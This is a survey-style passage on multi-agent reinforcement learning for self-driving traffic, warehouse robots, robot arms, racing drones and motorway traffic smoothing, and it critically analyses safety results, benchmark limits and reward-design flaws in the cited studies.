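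## What groups learn in simulated traffic and warehouses

The driving policies that Xu and colleagues trained at a single junction did much worse at an unfamiliar one. Other researchers have tried to solve this problem by training policies on far more simulated driving, with far more variety. Recordings of human drivers contain few near-crashes, so these researchers use self-play, in which copies of the policy being trained also drive the other cars. The other cars therefore drive better as the policy improves, which *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a driving simulator, describes as an automatic curriculum.

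### One policy for a whole city

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. They ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The road users start at random places on one of eight maps and travel to random destinations. One neural network controls them all, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user observes the road and the positions and speeds of its neighbours, but not their destinations. The network learns through PPO from individual rewards. A road user gains points for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and loses points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

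Copies of one policy would normally drive alike, so the simulator draws random weights for the terms of each car's reward and gives the car its own weights as an input. Suppose that running a red light saves time worth 0.1 points, and that the penalty is 1 point for one car and 0.02 for another. The same network learns to stop in the first case and drive on in the second. In the resulting traffic, some cars are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow. Each car's input excludes its neighbours' weights, so it has to be ready for all of these behaviours. After training, engineers can select a cautious driver by setting the weights, without retraining.

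A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the software discards up to 80% of the recorded moments and learns from the rest. The discarded moments are those in which an action turned out about as well as the critic had predicted.

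Some skills appeared late in training. In one test, a blocked motorway forced several lanes of cars to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other but could not merge across several lanes. All of them got through reliably only after 100 billion.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that the trained cars, driving among their own copies, went an average of 17.5 years and more than 3 million km before an incident. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe these incidents as collisions or departures from the road. The simulator detects collisions by checking whether the path of a car's corners from one step to the next crosses another car's outline, so it also catches brief contact between steps.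 It detects departures from the road by checking the car's centre and corners, along with points just beyond the road's edge that the car might overlap.

For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These figures do not show that the policy is safer than people. For the long test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances in the cars' motion, let the cars choose actions more often, and gave every road user weights that put safety first, leaving out the reckless drivers used in training. The result shows that cautious copies of one policy can share simulated roads for a very long time. That would be relevant to a fleet with its own roads, but it doesn't give an accident rate for driving among unfamiliar road users.

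Three public benchmarks provide traffic that the policy did not train with. CARLA is a driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes recorded on real roads. Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier result on each. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues inspected these collisions and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. In just over half, the simulated traffic made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car. Although the nuPlan and Waymax scenes came from real roads, no person reacted to the policy in them. The other vehicles follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration mainly from its speed and the gap ahead.

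### A smaller system with cheap collisions

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a much smaller network in a day on one graphics processor. They wanted dependable simulated traffic for testing self-driving systems, not a driver for real cars. They used nine-second scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, and one policy controlled up to 64 cars in each scene. A car earned 1 point for reaching the place where the recorded driver had ended up and lost 0.75 points for colliding or leaving the road.

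In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Because the scenes are short, this amounts to about one crash every 30 minutes of driving. Between 8 and 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure. These averages include parked cars and cars that started next to their goals. Among cars that had to move more than 2 m, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

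The reward makes some collisions worthwhile. A car can continue after a collision, so one that touches another car once and still arrives ends with 0.25 points, compared with 0 for a car that waits and runs out of time. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars with distant goals collided more often because they tried to squeeze past others within the nine seconds allowed. They attribute this to the time limit, but the reward probably contributes too, because a car loses fewer points for a collision than it gains for arriving.

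The cars also did worse in unusual situations. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the worst collision rates. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of cars that arrived fell from 100% to 53.5%, and collisions rose from zero to 10%. Fifteen more minutes of training brought arrivals back to 100% on the same 13 scenes, but it is unclear whether the cars could now turn round in others.

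### Self-play on the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues hope to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They followed Gigaflow's approach, using the open simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in an area of 200 m by 200 m. The simulator places 32 vehicles, ranging from bicycles to buses, and about a tenth of them start parked. It also adds as many as 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians, who cross the road on fixed paths and never react to traffic.

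The policy controls the 32 vehicles, each of which earns its own reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The vehicle comes close to its next waypoint | +0.25 |
| It hits another vehicle at *v* m/s | −C × (1 + 0.1*v*) |
| It hits the edge of the road at *v* m/s | −C × (1 + 0.1*v*) |
| It crosses a stop line while the light is red | −C |
| It accelerates, brakes or corners at more than 3 m/s² | Up to −0.01 per step |
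| It keeps near the centre of its lane and points along it | Small rewards and penalties at each step |
| It moves along its lane at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per step |

Each weight C is a separate random number between 0 and 1, which the vehicle receives as an input. A vehicle with a collision weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 points for hitting another at 10 m/s, less than it earns at one waypoint. With a weight of 1, it loses 2 points, as much as it earns at eight waypoints.

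Sisask and colleagues recorded which vehicles collided near the end of training. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1. Since the weights are spread evenly, only about 19% of pairs include such a vehicle, so these pairs were roughly four times as likely to collide as the others. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so it could not compensate by being careful. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this may be because both vehicles have to help avoid a collision.

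For the benchmarks, they set the weights to the most cautious values used in training. They tested a network similar to Gigaflow's and a Transformer, which can relate every object in a scene to every other. A higher score is better:

| Benchmark | Simpler network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
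| Waymax, overall score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision (lower is better) | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

Both Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on much less driving, 630 years for the simpler one and 57 for the Transformer. The Transformer's low CARLA score came mostly from breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes. Its rates of collision with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

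### A way round the red light

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84% happened because training and CARLA define a violation differently. In training, a car loses points for a red light only if it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

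The other 16% were reward hacking. In the simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the red light. This scored well under the training reward, because the car saved time and avoided the penalty for touching a red line. A safety filter that checks only distances would not prevent this if the oncoming lane were empty. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red. They could not explain why Gigaflow almost never ran red lights, although they believe its penalty worked in much the same way.

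Stop signs had a different problem. On the Tartu map, one symbol stands for both "stop" and "give way". The latter is much more common there, so the researchers set no penalty for crossing such a line. They inspected 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
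| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

A simple count of violations would therefore greatly overstate the danger. It would also hide the roughly 16 cases that matter most.

### Relying on others to give way

Sisask and colleagues tested which rules the policy had learned by building 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. The side-road car had a stop line, so it was supposed to give way. Copies of the policy drove both cars, and no collisions occurred. But the side-road car gave way in only 41% of the scenes, and the main-road car gave way in the other 59%. When the researchers hid the stop line from the policy, the outcome changed in one of the 63 scenes.

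The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. As with the doorway example earlier, going first is worthwhile only if the other car will almost certainly wait, and in self-play each car faces a copy of itself that has learned to respond. A human driver on the main road may expect the side-road car to wait, and so may not slow down at all.

Sisask and colleagues say one likely reason their policies did worse than Gigaflow is that the policies relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. They did not measure this reliance directly, but several failures are consistent with it. On some CARLA routes, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. The car and the approaching vehicle both braked, and then neither moved out of the way. Three of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane, and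 two happened when it failed to give way at a four-way stop. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, the car had moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Gigaflow also trained among copies of itself, so self-play does not have to produce this weakness to the same degree. Gigaflow had more practice, which may explain the difference, but no experiment has separated this from the systems' other differences.

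The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the person was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues propose larger networks, longer training and explicit rewards for such behaviour. Where a rule is hard to express as a reward, they suggest adding human driving data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

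### Training the whole traffic or a single car

Self-play may teach cars to depend on copies of themselves, so it might be better to train one car among traffic that follows recordings or fixed rules. Two papers from 2026 compared these options and reached different conclusions.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, June 2026) reported a benefit from letting the system being trained drive every car in the simulation. The researchers first trained a "teacher" by self-play, with rewards similar to Gigaflow's and exact information about every nearby object. A "student" that sees only camera images then learned to imitate the teacher. In one version of this second stage, students drove all the cars, and in the other, a student drove only one. On HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images of recorded streets, the student from the first version scored 33.2, compared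 with 30.1 for the student from the second.

| Difficulty of the HUGSIM scenes | Self-play student | Single-car student |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.8 | 61.8 |
| Medium | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Hard | 13.1 | 15.1 |
| Extreme | 24.6 | 24.3 |

The advantage came from the easy and medium scenes and disappeared in the harder ones, where one might expect practice with other drivers to help most. Rowe and colleagues attribute the overall gain to self-play scenes having more varied encounters and drawing training data from every car. The comparison does not show how much each factor contributed. It also covers only the training of the student, which learned by imitation rather than directly from reward.

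In September, a team at the carmaker Xiaomi reported in *DriveZero* (2026) that self-play helped only slightly on nuPlan. Their standard method trains one car by reinforcement learning, while the surrounding vehicles replay recordings or follow the Intelligent Driver Model. To add rare dangers, the simulator sometimes makes a vehicle ahead brake hard to a stop. The resulting policy scored 94.3 on a set of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8, so a policy can do very well on this benchmark without self-play.

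The Xiaomi team attributes the small benefit to the benchmark, nuPlan, where the other cars follow a formula and a policy therefore gains little from negotiating well. The team still chose self-play for its vehicles on real roads because it considers those interactions more natural. The team's explanation is plausible, but scores from a benchmark with such traffic can't confirm it. They also can't fully show whether a policy expects too much cooperation. Testing that would require other drivers who sometimes insist on their right of way and sometimes make mistakes.

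### Robots and pickers in a warehouse

A warehouse operator controls all the robots and can choose the layout, so the robots encounter fewer unfamiliar agents than cars do. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, used MARL to coordinate robots and human pickers in simulated warehouses. A manager policy assigns goals to the workers, and the workers' policies choose how to pursue them. All the policies share a training objective, such as the number of items picked per hour. Across a range of these warehouses, the trained teams picked items faster than teams using several standard industry methods.

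Those standard methods were hand-written rules for organising the work, so the result does not show that learning is better at keeping robots apart. A common way to do that is search-based path planning, which needs no training. In a simple version, the planner finds the shortest route for the first robot and reserves each floor cell on it for the time the robot will be there. It then plans the second robot's route around these reservations. If the first robot will be at a crossing four seconds after the start, the second robot has to wait or take another aisle. The planner also prevents two robots from swapping cells. The routes it returns are free of collisions as long as the robots keep to the timetable.

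When a planner routes robots one at a time, every route may be blocked for a robot late in the order, even though a solution would exist if an earlier robot had moved aside. A planner that computes all the routes together can find that solution, but in the worst case its computing time grows exponentially with the number of robots. The timetable also becomes invalid when a robot stops for a person, and the planner then has to hold the other robots or compute new routes.

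A learned policy can work together with a planner. The policy decides where each worker goes, which depends on demand and is hard to capture in rules, while the planner finds the routes. A poor decision by the policy then wastes time but does not cause a collision between robots. People are harder to include. In the simulations by Krnjaic and colleagues, the pickers belong to the trained team and pursue the goals they receive. A real picker may take a short cut or stop to help a colleague, and the pick rate does not measure how close the robots come to that person.

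### When learning cars choose their routes

Cars that learn to shorten their own trips can make other people's journeys longer, even if they never collide. Suppose 1,000 cars travel into a city every morning. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes, where *n* is the number of cars that use it. If half the drivers use each route out of habit, the bridge takes 20 minutes. Then 300 of the motorway drivers switch to cars that learn routes and are rewarded for short trips. These cars all move to the bridge, which then takes 26 minutes. The trip becomes 4 minutes shorter for each learning car and 6 minutes longer for each of the 500 people who already used the bridge.

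A team reward for the fleet would only partly solve this. To minimise its own total travel time, the fleet would send 250 of its 300 cars across the bridge, and the people there would still lose 5 minutes each. If the reward counted everyone's travel time, all 300 would stay on the motorway. Choosing whose delays to count therefore also decides how the fleet affects other road users.

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated a city and replaced a third of its human drivers with vehicles that learn their routes by reinforcement learning. They tried rewards ranging from selfish to altruistic and even malicious. The effect on the remaining drivers varied with the reward. Whenever the learning vehicles served their own interests, they had shorter travel times than the human drivers. The simulated humans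 chose routes according to a model, so real commuters might adapt to the new traffic differently.

### Outside the simulated world

Most of these driving policies also receive better information than a real car would. Self-play at this scale relies on exact lists of nearby objects, which, according to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors could supply. Sisask and colleagues assumed that their cars detect every vehicle perfectly, although walls hide some vehicles on a real street. Rowe and colleagues replaced the lists with simple rendered images, but their simulated world has no debris, unusual obstacles, weather or changes in light. A policy can't learn to slow down for ice if the simulator has none, and no amount of testing in that simulator would reveal the problem.

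A policy can fail even when it is only moved from one simulator to another. Early versions of the Tartu policies made no real progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. They improved only after Sisask and colleagues randomly varied the strength of each vehicle's steering and acceleration during training, by up to 10% in either direction, without including these changes in the policy's input. This method prepares a policy for differences within the chosen range, but not for kinds of differences that were left out of training.

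People are the largest gap in these models. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on making self-play cars drive more like humans, warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Counting collisions between copies of the same policy would not reveal this problem. In the 63 priority tests in Tartu, the cars never collided, even though the car with priority was usually the one that gave way.

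## Laboratory experiments with real robots and drones

The Tartu driving policies steered badly when moved from one simulator to another. Moving to a real machine is a bigger change, because no simulator copies its motors, sensors and radio exactly. Researchers still train most robot groups in simulation, where crashes damage no hardware. They vary the simulated physics at random, then run the finished policy on real robots without further learning, which is called zero-shot transfer. Laboratory tests measure how much of the simulated performance carries over.

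### From the simulator to the room

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues used a typical version of this method to train racing drones at the University of Zurich. During training, they varied each drone's mass by up to 5% and its thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10%, and delayed its commands by up to 40 milliseconds. They also added noise to the measurements and sometimes hid an opponent from the policy. As with the Tartu policies, this training prepares a policy only for differences within the chosen ranges.

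The sim-to-real gap is wider for robots with neighbours than for single robots, partly because of delay. At 22 m/s, the top speed in Zurich, a drone covers 0.88 m in 40 milliseconds, more than half the width of a racing gate. If an opponent turns during that time, the policy reacts to the opponent's old position.

Drones also disturb each other through the air they push downwards, called downwash. Geles and colleagues estimate its initial speed as

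v = √(T / (2ρA)),

where T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air and A the area the propellers sweep. For their 220-gram drones this gives about 7 m/s in a hover and 18 m/s at full thrust. Their simulator releases particles below each rotor and calculates the wind from them, which they call a very coarse approximation. To find out whether it helped, they had two drones circle with one half a metre above the other. When the lower drone's policy had trained without downwash, its height varied with the position of the upper drone. A policy trained with downwash held its height and sped up to get out of the wake.

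Position errors add up between robots. If the system misplaces each of two drones by 5 cm, the gap between them can be wrong by 10 cm, which is the collision radius in the Zurich simulator.

Neighbours can also leave sensing range or suddenly enter it. Two drones that detect each other at 3 m have almost four seconds to react if they close at 0.8 m/s, but only 0.15 seconds at 20 m/s. Garg and colleagues treat staying within communication range as a separate safety requirement for groups that depend on messages. The policy network must also accept a changing number of neighbours. One version of the Zurich policy had ten fixed slots for opponents, with zeros in the empty ones, and in simulation its drones hit gates more often than other drones. The final version uses an attention encoder, which summarises any number of opponents in any order.

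### From reciprocal rules to learned avoidance

Early methods for learned avoidance were compared with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a rule that involves no learning. Under ORCA, each robot rules out velocities that would soon lead to a collision with a neighbour, then picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. "Reciprocal" means that each robot makes half of the correction and relies on the other for the rest.

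Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate how long a robot will take to reach its goal, given its own position and velocity and those of its neighbours. The robot uses these estimates to choose a velocity, without exchanging messages or knowing where the others are going. In simulation, the learned method improved the time to reach the goal by more than 26% compared with ORCA. The faster times do not show that the robots were safer.

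The method also required perfect sensing, as *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. A real robot would first have to detect and track every neighbour, and any mistake would be passed on to the policy. *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead has all robots share one policy, which each runs on data from its own onboard sensors. The 2018 work also turns raw sensor readings directly into movement, which removes the need for tracking but provides no check for bad commands.

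Cui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Observation-Based Certifiable Safe Policy for Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation*, used a control barrier function to correct a learned policy's commands. The method relies only on sensor measurements and a learned prediction of how the surroundings will move, so it guarantees safety only with high probability. They tested it in simulation and on real robots. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a central filter that makes the smallest correction to the drones' learned plan needed for safety, also with a probabilistic guarantee. The researchers designed each plan to end where the drones could continue safely, and tested the system in simulation and in flight.

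### Blocking unsafe actions in Bonn

Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bonn used a filter during training as well as afterwards. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, they taught three wheeled robots to travel in formation when only the formation's centre had a target. The robots learned by MARL with centralised training. Each observed 40 laser distances, the relative positions of two neighbours and the centre's distance from its target. Elnagdi (2026) describes the experiments in detail in a dissertation, *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*.

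The filter on each robot uses model predictive control. Twenty times a second, it predicts the robot's movement several steps ahead, searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest total penalty, carries out the first command and discards the rest. The total combines penalties for changing the policy's proposed action, for the size of later commands, and for nearing a neighbour or an obstacle. The last penalty has the largest weight, but it is not a hard limit. The collision-free record in Bonn is therefore an experimental result, without a proof like the one for the backup filter of Xu and colleagues.

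In simulation, the robots learned to keep their formation to within half a metre after about 1,000 episodes with the filter and about 4,000 without it, largely because collisions no longer cut their practice short. The training also penalised the filter's corrections, so the trained policy needed fewer. In 1,000 simulated trials with obstacles, the trained robots had no collisions with the filter on and collided in 2.5% of trials with it off.

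The real tests used two TurtleBot 2 robots and one TurtleBot 4, while the simulations used TurtleBot 3s. The comparison policy, MASAC (a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic), ran without a filter.

| Test on real robots | Runs with each method | Bonn method | MASAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five starting arrangements | 10 | No collisions | 0.5 to 2.5 collisions per run, depending on the arrangement |
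| S-shaped path | 3 | No collisions | 7.3 collisions per run |
| Obstacles | 4 | No collisions | Every run failed through a collision |

The 17 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 16%. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the policy. In simulation, adding the filter to MASAC eliminated its collisions too, but the robots then ran out of time in 40% of trials with obstacles.

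Elnagdi also ran an untrained policy, which moves at random, on the real robots to show that they could learn without colliding. Full training on the real robots would have taken about 100 hours, so the group did it in simulation. The real robots therefore ran only policies from the start and end of training. They were not tested with policies from the stages in between, which may already make robots move purposefully but still respond wrongly to nearby robots.

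Larger teams, tested only in simulation, had no collisions but often got stuck. Three robots reached 99% of their goals and eight reached 70%. They missed the rest because they blocked each other's way and ran out of time. A planner that used no learning also had no collisions, but it reached only 13.9% of goals in tests without obstacles. It sent every robot towards the same central point while keeping the robots apart, so its result is weak evidence about planners that give each robot its own target.

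### Robot arms in a shared workspace

Several robot arms working together can finish a factory job sooner, but people usually plan the movements by hand, which often takes hundreds or thousands of hours. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to assign tasks to the arms, order the tasks and plan the arms' paths. The network controls all the arms using complete information, so it is a central controller rather than a group of separate learners.

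The network earns reward for each task an arm completes and loses some for each arm that tries to move into a collision. The simulator blocks any such move by setting that arm's speed to zero for the 0.1-second step. After training on about a million random layouts, the network could plan for eight arms and 40 tasks in a layout it had not seen. In a test with 20 tasks, going from four arms to eight cut the average time from about 7.5 to 4.5 seconds.

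Lai and colleagues then used four real Franka Panda arms. A network that they had trained to keep a margin of 1 cm made the whole plan in the simulator, software smoothed it, and the arms replayed it. Planning in advance has a safety advantage, since engineers can inspect every movement before the arms move. But smoothing alters the path that the simulator checked, and a real arm can't stop as abruptly as a simulated one, so the finished plan needs another collision check.

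A replayed plan also can't respond to a misplaced part or a hand in the workspace. Lai and colleagues name perception and accurate tracking as problems to solve before arms can plan as they move. They don't report how many times they ran the arms, so their demonstration shows that the plans can work on real arms but not how often a plan would fail.

### Drones that race each other

The Zurich races are a harder test because each drone's route depends on what its opponents do. Up to four drones at a time flew three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates. They had no safety filter. Each had learned from its own reward, which gave 1 point per metre of progress towards the next gate, a small bonus for the drone's place in the race and a penalty for coming within 20 cm of an opponent.

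A drone that hits another at 20 m/s loses about 1.2 points, as much as it earns for 1.2 m of progress. The loss of future rewards is a larger deterrent, because most collisions end the episode. At 15 m/s, with 50 decisions a second, a drone earns about 0.3 points per decision. With a discount factor of 0.985, it can expect about 0.3/(1 − 0.985) = 20 points from future progress, which it loses if a crash ends the episode.

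Geles and colleagues trained the policy against a "league" of opponents, which were its own earlier versions three-quarters of the time and otherwise came from 20 fixed policies, including four that ignored other drones completely. Simulated races showed the benefit of this variety. When four policies learned together, they avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on different lines through the course. When each raced copies of itself instead, the drones completed only about 60% of the course on average because the other drones' behavior no longer complemented their own. League-trained drones completed about 90% of the course in groups of four, but only 56% in groups of eight, a size they had not trained in.

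In the real races, some of the drones flew against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion.

| Drones in the race | Races | Flights by learned policies | Course completed by learned policies | Course completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two learned | 3 | 6 | 100% | – |
| Three learned | 3 | 9 | 100% | – |
| Four learned | 3 | 12 | 90.9% | – |
| One learned, one human pilot | 5 | 5 | 100% | 53.3% |
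| Three learned, one human pilot | 4 | 12 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

Average course completion understates how often drones collided. In the last row, two learned drones collided in one of the four races, but average completion stayed above 90% because they had already passed some gates and the other flights finished. In the one-against-one races, a learned drone touched Schaepper's drone once and still completed the course. At least one learned drone also failed to finish in the races with four drones. Overall, a learned drone crashed or touched another drone in at least 3 of the 18 races.

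Schaepper completed every solo trial, so his crashes came from racing against other drones. Geles and colleagues conclude that people take more risks when they fall behind, while the learned policies keep steady safety margins. Schaepper said that a poor start leads pilots to take riskier lines. But he saw only what his drone's camera showed, whereas the policies received the position and velocity of every drone. The policies also finished ahead of him in nearly every race, so these races give little evidence of how they behave when they have to catch up with a person.

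Racing rewards can also teach drones to cause crashes. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of 32-gram drones to race. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost 2 points for its own crash and nothing for causing its opponent's. In one real race, the leader took a wide line into a gate and its opponent hit the frame.

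Pasumarti and colleagues compared their competitively trained policy with one trained alone to fly fast. Neither policy had collisions in simulation, but both did in the real room, the competitive policy less often. The competitive policy also beat a third policy, which they had trained with a different reward, in 66% of 50 simulated races. On the same course in the real room, all three races between them ended in a draw because the competitive policy crashed, twice while clearly ahead. The third policy had transferred poorly from simulation to real drones, and it endangered the other drone by behaving unlike anything the competitive policy had met in training.

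### The limits of a well-measured room

The four experiments differed in how much help the robots had from their surroundings:

| Experiment | Source of positions | Where the policy ran | Real trials | People within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn robots | Onboard lasers for obstacles; source of robot positions not reported | Not reported | 17 runs | Not reported |
| RoboBallet | Computer model of the workspace | On a computer, before the arms moved | Number not reported | Not reported |
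| Zurich drones | Motion capture with 42 cameras | One desktop computer | 18 races with several drones and 13 solo flights | One remote pilot; his position and any bystanders not reported |
| Pasumarti and colleagues' drones | Motion capture with 25 cameras | Off the drones, with commands sent by radio | Three races per pairing | Not reported |

Real trials can expose errors that a policy learned from its simulator. The clearest examples are the racing crashes that never occurred in simulation. In 17 Bonn runs, by contrast, neither the filter's simple motion model nor the change of robot type caused a collision, though either could have.

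Motion capture, however, removes much of the difficulty that robots elsewhere have in locating one another. Wall-mounted cameras can track an opponent that a drone's own camera would miss, and they give every drone the same position data. With onboard sensors, two robots can get different measurements of the gap between them, and each may act as if the other will move. The flights of Gadipudi and colleagues also depended on wall cameras.

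Central computing also makes a group look more independent than it is. Each Zurich drone chose its actions from its own observations, but one desktop ran every policy. This meant that no messages had to pass between machines, but a failure of that desktop would have affected every drone. The drones were also nearly identical, each weighing between 217 and 223 grams. Warehouse robots carry different loads and wear at different rates, so a policy may misjudge how quickly a neighbouring robot can stop.

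None of the four experiments tested how the robots behave with a person in their path. The consequences of a mistake would vary greatly between the experiments. The Bonn robots could drive at no more than 1 m/s, while a Zurich drone at full speed has about 53 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a one-kilogram weight dropped from over 5 metres. Geles and colleagues propose replacing motion capture with cameras on the drones, which would let them fly outside specially equipped rooms. Each drone would then see only part of the race, and no one has yet measured how often the drones would collide under those conditions.

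## Trials on public roads

The robots and drones in the laboratory experiments mostly encountered one another, but two learned systems have affected ordinary commuters on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour to smooth out stop-and-go waves. In March 2024, policies trained by MARL began setting the speed limits on 67 overhead signs. Although the signs are not robots, they influence far more vehicles than any robot group described so far.

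### How a few cars can damp a wave

A stop-and-go wave can start when one driver in dense traffic brakes slightly. The driver behind reacts a little late and has to brake harder, and so does the next. If each driver slows down by 5% more than the one in front, a 1 m/s drop in speed grows to 2.7 m/s after 20 cars and to 18.7 m/s after 60, which is enough to stop traffic moving at 67 km/h. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road.

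A single car can damp the wave by leaving a larger gap and driving at a steady speed. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 20 m/s and 20 seconds at 10 m/s. A follower that holds 15 m/s falls back 100 m during the fast phase and makes it up during the slow one. It never has to brake, so the drivers behind it don't either. But it needs 100 m of extra space, which other drivers may move into, and a way to estimate the average speed of the traffic ahead.

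In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers tested this idea with 22 cars on a circular track, controlling only one of them. That car reduced the variance in speed by 50 to 80% and fuel consumption by 20 to 40%, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). The controlled car followed a hand-written rule, and no outside traffic could fill the gap in front of it.

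### Training one car to help those behind it

For I-24, the consortium used reinforcement learning with a single learning agent. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that directly chooses the car's acceleration. In the one-lane simulator, the first car replays a drive that an instrumented car recorded on I-24. The learning car follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. These drivers are simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, using settings that make traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. Training the policy with PPO on 50-second pieces of four recorded drives took about six hours on 90 processors.

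The policy receives the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It also receives target speeds for the car's position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. A central server, the speed planner, calculates these targets from commercial traffic data that are about three minutes old. If a wave moves backwards at 5 m/s, it has travelled 900 m by the time the data arrive, so a car that followed only the target speed could slow down in the wrong place.

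At each step, the reward is

r = −0.06·E − 0.02·a² − 0.6·P − 0.005·h/v,

where E is the average fuel consumption of the learning car and the 24 behind it, *a* is its acceleration, *h* is the gap ahead and *v* is its speed. P is 1 if the gap is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages large gaps and applies only when the gap exceeds 10 m and the speed exceeds 1 m/s. Because E includes the followers' fuel, the formula works much like a team reward, even though only one car is learning.

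Jang and colleagues needed several attempts to find a suitable reward. The first version penalized only fuel use and acceleration, and they found that the simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. For example, if a car loses 0.1 points per step and a crash ends the episode, a car that crashes after 20 steps loses 2 points, while one that drives safely for 500 steps loses 50. The second version added a point for every step and a penalty for bad gaps between cars, but the crashes continued. They stopped with the third version, which counted the fuel used by the whole line of cars and included rewards further into the future. The cars then kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty based on the size of the gap.

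In the simulator, fixed rules override the policy when the gap becomes too small or too large. The car brakes at 3 m/s² if the gap falls below

6 × (v + 4v/30 + 1 − v_ahead),

where v_ahead is the speed of the car in front. When both cars drive at 30 m/s, this minimum is 30 m. However, if the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m, while the learning car needs 150 m and has only 86 m available. The rule therefore does not guarantee safety in every situation that the simulator's permitted gaps allow. Jang and colleagues point out that the real cars had many other safeguards.

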